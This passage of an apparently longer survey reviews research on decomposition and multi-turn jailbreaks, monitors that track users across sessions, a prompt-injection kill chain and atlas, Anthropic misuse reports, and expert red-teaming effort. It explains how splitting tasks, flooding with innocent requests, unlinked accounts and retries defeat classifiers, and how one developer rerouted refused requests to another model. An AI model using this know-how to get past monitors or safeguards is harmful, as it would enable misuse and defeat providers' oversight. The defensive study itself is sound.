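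In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured the effect of separate conversations more directly. They took two prohibited goals, one concerning a weapon and one concerning online fraud, and had an expert divide each into parts. They gave the same parts to nine models in three ways, with 20 runs for each combination of model, goal and method. On average, attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when all the parts were in one message, 26% when they were in successive turns of one conversation, and 37.4% when each had its own conversation. Refusals fell in the same order. Splitting made no real difference on Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. A run counted as a success once it achieved half of the items on a checklist, so the 37.4% includes incomplete attacks.

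Models sometimes give useful help even when they partly refuse. Liao and colleagues tested eight models on the separate parts of 600 harmful tasks. GPT-5.2 refused outright 1.8% of the time and partially 19.2% of the time, yet its combined answers were among the more useful ones. An attacker can use the information that a partial refusal still gives, so a provider that counts partial refusals as successful defences will overestimate its protection.

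### Monitors that follow a user

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built a test for defences that remember earlier requests. They wanted questions that weak models get wrong, well-guarded models refuse and capable models without such safeguards can answer. From 4,800 candidates, they kept 50 biology questions, along with some on cybersecurity. GPT-5 answered the biology questions correctly 1% of the time when asked directly and at most 19% of the time under four kinds of jailbreak. Splitting the questions raised this to between 45% and 51%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused less often, ordinary jailbreaks did slightly better than splitting.

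Checking requests one at a time detected little. Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60 (0.5 is guessing) on the parts of split questions, and 0.76 after training on examples of this attack. The same training gave an AUC of 0.89 on jailbreak prompts. The harmless requests used for comparison were parts of permitted questions on similar subjects, which makes the test hard but fair.

Brown and colleagues then judged users instead of individual requests. Checking a user's most recent messages together worked until the attacker sent enough innocent ones to push the suspicious ones out of that recent set. They therefore scored every message, kept each user's 30 most suspicious, and had a classifier read those together. With Llama-3-70B as the classifier, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86, but with the specially trained Llama Guard it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Adding innocent requests still caused many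 more false alarms.

An AUC of 0.86 is also hard to translate into a working defence. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) recommends reporting the catch rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, because an operator can tolerate stopping only a small fraction of harmless traffic. It also describes an experiment in which a coding agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Showing the monitors more history didn't help, and only a monitor that tracked suspicious signs as they accumulated caught the agent.

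Sequential monitors work on a similar principle, judging the whole list of sub-tasks each time a new one arrives. Liao and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues showed lightweight models can do this effectively, provided that the whole history is in one conversation. If a task is split between conversations, the sub-tasks first have to be collected into one list.

Isak and Dressman combine evidence from all of an account's sessions, and they track what the user has obtained instead of what the user seems to intend. Experts list the components that each kind of attack requires. Their system, Magnet, records which of these components each session produced, adds them to a permanent inventory for that user, and raises an alarm when the inventory covers a chosen share of any attack's list. Isak and Dressman prefer this to a running summary, which has to discard details before anyone knows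 which will matter. In their tests, a detector that compressed the history became less accurate when the history filled with harmless sessions or repeated requests.

A permanent inventory can raise false alarms about heavy users. As an invented example, suppose an attack needs four components, the alarm goes off at three, and each component has an independent 1% chance of appearing in any session of an innocent programmer. About 2% of such programmers would set off the alarm within 20 sessions, and 91% within 200. Security researchers would be most at risk, because their work involves these components far more often. Letting entries expire would help them, but also an attacker who is prepared to wait.

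### Searching for related requests

A provider can also find related requests by their content. In Liao and colleagues' defence, a search model retrieves the stored requests most closely related to a new one, and a safety classifier assesses them all together. Ordinary search models match requests with similar meanings, so they are of little use when one part of a project concerns batteries and another concerns sensors. Liao and colleagues therefore trained a small model (22 million parameters) to group requests that serve the same task.

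On reworded requests, Llama-3.1-8B detected 49.5% of the harmful ones when it received one related request and 76.5% when it received five. It detected 77.5% when given random parts of the correct task, which no real system could supply, so better searching would add little at that point. About 91% of the alarms were correct, but that figure depends on how many test requests were harmful. If half were harmful, the false-alarm rate was about 7%, or some 70,000 false alarms in a million mostly harmless requests.

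Even in a store of 50,000 real user requests, the search's top result belonged to the right task 95.7% of the time. When Liao and colleagues added similar-looking requests from other tasks, of which a large provider would have many, the figure fell to 77.2%. When they added more competing tasks, the search models they compared found the right task for only 51% to 62% of the harmful requests.

### When accounts cannot be linked

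A provider that finds related requests still can't tell whether one person will receive all the answers. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* examines what happens when an attacker can use accounts that the provider cannot connect. The provider's records could be identical whether three strangers each ask for one part or one attacker asks for all three under different names.

The paper derives the best result any defender could achieve. Assume that the attacker tries each part once and that nothing distinguishes those requests from innocent ones for the same part. To stop a task, the defender blocks whichever of its parts the fewest innocent people want. Let D be the number of innocent requests for those parts, added up over all tasks, and B the number of innocent requests that the defender is willing to refuse. The lowest achievable attack success rate is then

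max(0, 1 − B/D).

The researchers tested this with 91 programming tasks made up of 365 parts in total. With one innocent request per part, a defender must refuse 91 of the 365 innocent requests (25%) to stop every attack. A defender who may refuse only 1% of them can stop about 4% of the attacks.

They then tested ten policies on a larger set, with 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts. A policy was acceptable if it refused at most 1% of these requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The table shows some results for a single attempt alongside those of an ideal defender.

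| Policy | Attack success | Harmless requests for the same parts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Judge a running summary with each new request | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Know exactly what each request provides, pool all accounts | 0% | 22.3% |
| Know exactly what each request provides, keep accounts separate | 100% | 0% |
| Know who will combine the answers | 0% | 0% |

The running summary was the best of the realistic policies that stayed within both limits. The third and fourth rows are more informative because they show that understanding the requests perfectly is not enough. A defence that pools all accounts treats unrelated users as one suspect, and one that judges each account separately misses an attacker who splits the task between several innocent-looking accounts.

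Defences can do better when innocent users return under recognisable accounts and the attacker always appears as a newcomer. Distrusting newcomers can then stop every single-attempt attack by refusing about 0.8% of harmless requests. But with a 1% limit on refusals, attack success rises to 37% when everyone may try twice and 92% when they may try 16 times. Some of that rise comes from how the researchers count refusals. If they count only innocent users whose every attempt fails, the theoretical limit doesn't change with retries. The realistic monitors did get worse, however, and one that stopped every attack at the first attempt let through 99% when the attacker could retry once.

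The tasks are synthetic, and the researchers chose how many innocent people wanted each part, which strongly affects the results. On unfamiliar tasks with only one harmless request for each attack request, the running summary stayed within the limits and held attack success to 40% at the first attempt, but attack success rose to 84% by the fifth. Defence is therefore more promising for parts that few innocent people need.

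### Which steps the remedies reach

In the attack tree, every part that the attacker needs is a separate branch under the AND node, and below each part is an OR node listing the places to get it. The usual remedies reach different points:

| Remedy | Step it reaches | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Linking by account | The remaining parts, once the earlier ones look suspicious together | Several accounts |
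| Limits on volume | Retries and large campaigns | A task with few parts |
| Identity checks for sensitive uses | Access to the unusual parts | Parts that look ordinary |
| Delayed review | Access for the next attack | Finishing before the review |

The better results above depend on linking requests by account, which is worth doing even though attackers can open new accounts. Brown and colleagues argue that switching accounts takes money and effort and may itself look unusual. They also point out that Anthropic disrupted a real espionage campaign partly by banning accounts. Linking requests over months reduces privacy, because the provider has to keep and search people's conversations, including those about their health or legal troubles. Liao and colleagues list consent, retention, access and auditing among the unsolved problems, and present their own method as an aid to monitoring and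 triage, not a finished defence.

Limits on the total number of exchanges do little against a single small task. The attacks in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* took about six exchanges and those in Brown and colleagues' test took at most twelve, fewer than many people send in an afternoon. A low overall limit would mostly inconvenience researchers and programmers who have legitimate reasons for heavy use. A limit on retries is more useful, because a second attempt helped so much in the experiments with unlinked accounts.

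Identity checks make each new account harder to get, so they support the other remedies. Brown and colleagues suggest providers could draw on the "know your customer" rules that banks follow. Checking everyone would exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Checking only sensitive uses is less intrusive, but it works only if at least one necessary part of the task looks sensitive, and attackers split tasks to avoid that. Where such a part exists, a university researcher could probably pass the check easily, while an independent researcher or a student might lose access to material they need.

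Delayed review lets an analyst weigh weeks of evidence without interrupting anyone. But the attacker already has the answers by the time of the review, so it can stop only a slow attack or the next one. It suits repeated fraud much better than a task that is catastrophic the first time it succeeds.

All four remedies work only within one company's service. An attacker can get one part from a second provider and another from an open model, as in Jones and colleagues' experiment, so a control at one provider can make a part no harder to get than it is from the next source. Providers could share records to close some of these gaps, but more companies would hold the same private conversations.

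None of this applies to the step where the attacker combines the answers. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* suggests restricting tools, running code in a sealed environment and controlling what leaves it. If an AI agent has to assemble and run a program inside the provider's system, the provider can inspect the complete program before it runs. An attacker who copies the pieces out as text avoids that inspection.

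## Incidents, misuse reports and expert red-teaming

Researchers who test a defence choose the attack, the target model and the budget. Real attackers make their own choices, so records of real incidents are a useful check on the test results. But these records include only the attacks that somebody noticed, investigated and chose to make public.

### A kill chain for malicious prompts

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) adapt the kill chain to attacks on software that contains a language model, such as an email assistant or a coding tool. Their co-author Bruce Schneier popularised attack trees. The team calls the attacks "promptware", meaning prompts that make an application's model behave like malware, and analyses 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. The last column below shows how many of these cases involved each stage, according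 to the paper's table of incidents.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Gets instructions into the text the model reads (prompt injection) | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | Gets the model past its refusals or the application's rules (jailbreaking) | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | Has the model find out what data and tools it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | Leaves the instructions where the model will read them again | 17 |
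| Command and control | Sends new instructions to the compromised application | 2 |
| Lateral movement | Spreads to other applications, agents or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | Steals data, runs code, moves money or obtains prohibited output | 36 |

Someone who tries to talk a chatbot into a prohibited answer goes through only three of these stages: sending the message is initial access, getting past the refusal is privilege escalation (jailbreaking), and the prohibited answer is the action on the objective. Every turn of a gradual escalation therefore falls within the jailbreaking stage, and Brodt and colleagues mention multi-turn methods only as one of several ways to jailbreak a model. An analyst would still have to draw an attack tree of the conversation within that stage to find out which turn to defend.

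The chain is also less strict than the 2011 original. Brodt and colleagues say that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry out several at once. An attacker who already knows the application doesn't need reconnaissance. Command and control requires persistence, but the other stages require neither. Jailbreaking is unnecessary if the injected instructions ask for something the model would do for any user. Three of the 36 cases didn't involve jailbreaking, so even a perfect defence against it would not have stopped them. Only the first and last stages occur in every case, which is nearly true by definition, since every attack has to start somewhere and achieve something.

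These cases are weak evidence about conversations. Under privilege escalation, most entries say that the attacker overrode the application's instructions or bypassed one of its controls. Only two mention a role-play jailbreak.

### How far the attacks got

Brodt and colleagues argue that attacks have grown from two or three stages to four or more. This is how the cases divide by period:

| Period | Cases | Four or more stages | Five stages |
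|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 22 | 9 |

The abstract gives the total with four or more stages as "at least twenty-one", although the table adds up to 22. The introduction gives it as at least fifteen, which is the figure for the last period alone. The discrepancy is minor and doesn't affect the argument.

The growth is less certain than the totals suggest. The share of attacks with four or more stages rose from 58% in 2024 to 71% in the last period, but if two more of the 2024 attacks had reached four stages, the share would have fallen. The first five-stage attack was in March 2024, and no attack since then has had more than five stages. The clearest change is between 2023 and 2024, but there are only three cases from 2023.

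The counts also depend on how Brodt and colleagues defined and coded the stages. They count an attack as having persistence if the malicious text sits in an inbox or shared document until the application retrieves it, so an attacker can complete two stages by sending one email. Nine of the 17 cases with persistence are of this kind. If these didn't count as persistence, the number of attacks that reached four stages would fall from 22 to 17. Part of the growth may be due to companies connecting their models to more inboxes and documents.

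Brodt and colleagues also chose prominent cases, many of which are demonstrations by researchers, who have more to publish when an attack gets further. Attacks that failed at the second stage don't appear, so the table can't show how often any stage stops an attacker.

### Sorting attacks by how they are written

*PIAtlas*, an atlas of prompt injection (Damianakis and Psounis, October 2026), instead sorts injected text by how it works on the model. Its six classes include text that imitates a trusted source, such as the application's own instructions; text that hides its meaning from inspection; and text that applies social pressure. Damianakis and Psounis compared their scheme with 44 earlier ones and classed the promptware chain as organised by stage, with the delivery method, the attacker's goal and the target mixed in.

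The two schemes are compatible, because the same disguised message could serve at several stages. But neither describes how one turn affects the next, which is what an escalation depends on. The atlas treats the turn structure of an attack as part of its delivery and labels each turn separately. It also excludes many jailbreaks. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak as an attack on the model's own safety training, and an injection as text that overrides the instructions of an application or its user. Under these definitions, someone who asks a model directly for prohibited instructions, with no application around it, is not performing an injection, because there is nothing to override. Brodt and colleagues instead treat jailbreaking as a step that follows injection in the same attack.

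The atlas offers some evidence about how attackers respond to a defence. In one public competition, people attacked a simulated email assistant and could revise their messages after seeing what its defences did. In a sample of their messages, 69% used disguised text and 76% imitated a trusted source, compared with 5% and 35% in researchers' collections. These differences are consistent with attackers changing methods when the obvious ones stop working. But the competitors and the researchers were different people with different tasks, so the defences may not explain the whole difference.

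Competitions also record failed attempts, which incident lists leave out. In this competition and a similar one, about 2% of distinct submissions achieved their objective.

### Divided tasks in Anthropic's misuse reports

Companies that run models can sometimes observe an attack in progress. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and divided break-ins into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate by itself, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a stolen password worked. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their own software kept track of the whole attack and combined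 the results from different sessions.

The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. At its peak, the system made several requests per second, a rate no human could match. Someone who splits one prohibited question into five parts and asks them over an afternoon creates no such signal. The case supports monitoring activity over time, but it doesn't show that this would catch a small split task.

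Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In three of its cases, the requests looked harmless one at a time or the work was spread over many sessions:

| Case | How the actors divided the work | How Anthropic noticed | Progress by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance malware, Iran | Ordinary-looking web-development requests, with later work in smaller sessions | Not stated | Tools built and tested |
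| Guided weapons, Yemen | Many sessions, none of which revealed the full purpose | Internal investigation into suspected weapons work | One rocket test-fired, apparently unsuccessfully |
| Defence procurement, Russia | Price requests, tender documents and supplier searches | Not stated | Orders in progress |

The Iranian case is the closest to a real-world comparison of direct requests and task splitting. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently once the user split the work into fragments and continued in later sessions. This agrees with Isak and Dressman's experiment, where attacks succeeded most often when each part had its own conversation. But Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the fragmented requests, so the size of the difference is unknown.

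In the Yemeni case, the safeguards blocked many requests but not all. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that it could keep running without Claude. In the Russian case, the actor's requests involved everyday purchasing paperwork, which Anthropic says makes such work particularly difficult to identify.

A single blocked request can also start an investigation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier stopped someone from getting help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. The classifier blocked everything connected with the application, but Anthropic investigated further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it. This is a good reason to investigate early alarms even when the block worked.

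The platform's developer worked around Claude's refusals, much as one would expect from an attack tree. The software sent another company's model the requests that Claude would refuse, and the developer later wrote a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. The operator was back within days of Anthropic banning the accounts. In another case, a researcher outside the United States spent weeks using Anthropic's weakest models to plan bird flu experiments, because the classifiers on the stronger models would have blocked the work. Anthropic estimated that the researcher got much less help than a stronger model would have given. So a defence that only diverts attackers can still be worthwhile if the next route is less useful to them.

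None of these records can show how common split tasks are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups send their requests openly and 100 split them up. If a company catches 60 of the first group and 5 of the second, its reports will contain twelve times as many open attacks as split ones, even though both were equally common. Anthropic also says that the cases in its 2026 report are its most notable and novel, not typical misuse. It can observe only the use of its own models, so its account of an attack leaves out any part that the attacker gets elsewhere.

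### What 832 banned accounts were doing

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches what each account did to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour. Automated safeguards and human investigators each found some of the accounts.

Most of the attackers wanted help with preparation. About 69% used a model to develop tools, mainly malware, while only 6.5% used one to move through a network they had already entered. A company whose model helps to write malware can observe that work, although the owner of the target network can't. This partly answers an old objection to the kill chain, that defenders can't observe its early stages. Anthropic makes a similar point about propaganda campaigns, which it may notice during planning, before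 a social media company has any posts to examine. The provider then tends to lose sight of the operation once it goes live.

The same data suggests that the number of techniques in an attack, or of stages as Brodt and colleagues count them, is a poor guide to risk. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the attacker was, how much the model contributed and how much harm was done or possible. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign scored 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Across all 832 accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was weak (0.27). The espionage group stood out because its software linked the steps of its attack together and let the model carry them out with little supervision. The risk score is Anthropic's own, so this isn't independent evidence.

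The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which makes split tasks harder to find. An attacker who reveals very little in each session is less likely to be banned and, if banned, less likely to be included in the sample.

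### Expert time as the cost at the root

Expert red-teaming measures how much effort a skilled person needs to get past a defence, which incident reports can't do. In an attack tree, this is the effort required to reach the root, and a timed test measures it directly, without anyone having to list the routes.

The best-documented early example is *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), for which Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defended versions of Llama-3-8B. The defences were RR and CYGNET, which alter the model's internal representations; LAT, which trains the model against attacks on those representations; and DERTA, which trains it to refuse even partway through an answer. The red-teamers used a chat window to pursue 240 harmful goals from HarmBench. Up to three people tried each goal, with up to 30 minutes each. Human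 reviewers and GPT-4o then checked the successes.

The third column below is the average time a successful attack took. It leaves out time spent on failures, so the last column adds a rough correction that assumes each failed goal took a full half-hour.

| Defence | Goals achieved | Minutes per successful attack | Minutes of work per success, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 13.9 | 42 |
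| LAT | 75.4% | 17.3 | 27 |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 12.6 | 17 |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 16.5 | 29 |

The correction changes the ranking. RR looks like one of the easier defences to break if we count only the successes, but it took the red-teamers the most work per goal achieved. The true figures could be higher, because more than one person worked on some goals.

The difference is far larger in a second experiment, on a model whose developers had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge. Li, Han and colleagues dropped the time limit and stopped after 240 hours of total work. The red-teamers recovered answers to 22 of 43 questions (51.2%). Successful attempts took 20.5 minutes on average, but the total work was nearly 11 hours per answer recovered. Some of that time was due to the red-teamers' lack of training in biology, so an expert attacker might have needed much less. Even so, a record that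 reports only how long successful attempts took can greatly understate the total effort.

These times are upper limits on how long an attacker needs to reach the root of the attack tree. Another expert might find a quicker route, and anyone with a copy of the successful conversation may be able to reuse it in minutes. Li, Han and colleagues point out that their red-teamers had to work through many goals, whereas a real attacker with a single goal could spend weeks on it or recruit help. They also set no limit on the number of messages, so the results don't show whether limits on accounts or retries would help.

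The total effort needed to reach an attack tree's root doesn't show which step took the most. Of the successful HarmBench attacks, 91.62% used more than one turn, but nobody limited the red-teamers to a single message, so it isn't clear how many of those attacks needed the extra turns. Escalation worked on all four defences, but so did other tactics, including direct requests and disguised wording. The public dataset contains 537 successful conversations with 2,912 prompts, or about 5.4 per conversation. It leaves out failed attempts, so it can't show where the defences held. To measure the effort one step requires, an experimenter could add a defence at that step alone, randomly assign red-teamers to the versions with and without it, and compare their total time per success.

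Tests on newer systems suggest that reaching the root of the attack tree can take much more effort than it did in the 2024 tests. Testers trying to bypass Anthropic's constitutional classifiers made more than 50,000 attempts for each high-risk vulnerability they found, even against the older design. That figure combines the efforts of many testers, so a skilled attacker would probably need far fewer attempts, and the number of attempts can't be converted precisely into hours. The comparison with 2024 is also loose, because the earlier tests covered many kinds of harm and used a small model without classifiers.
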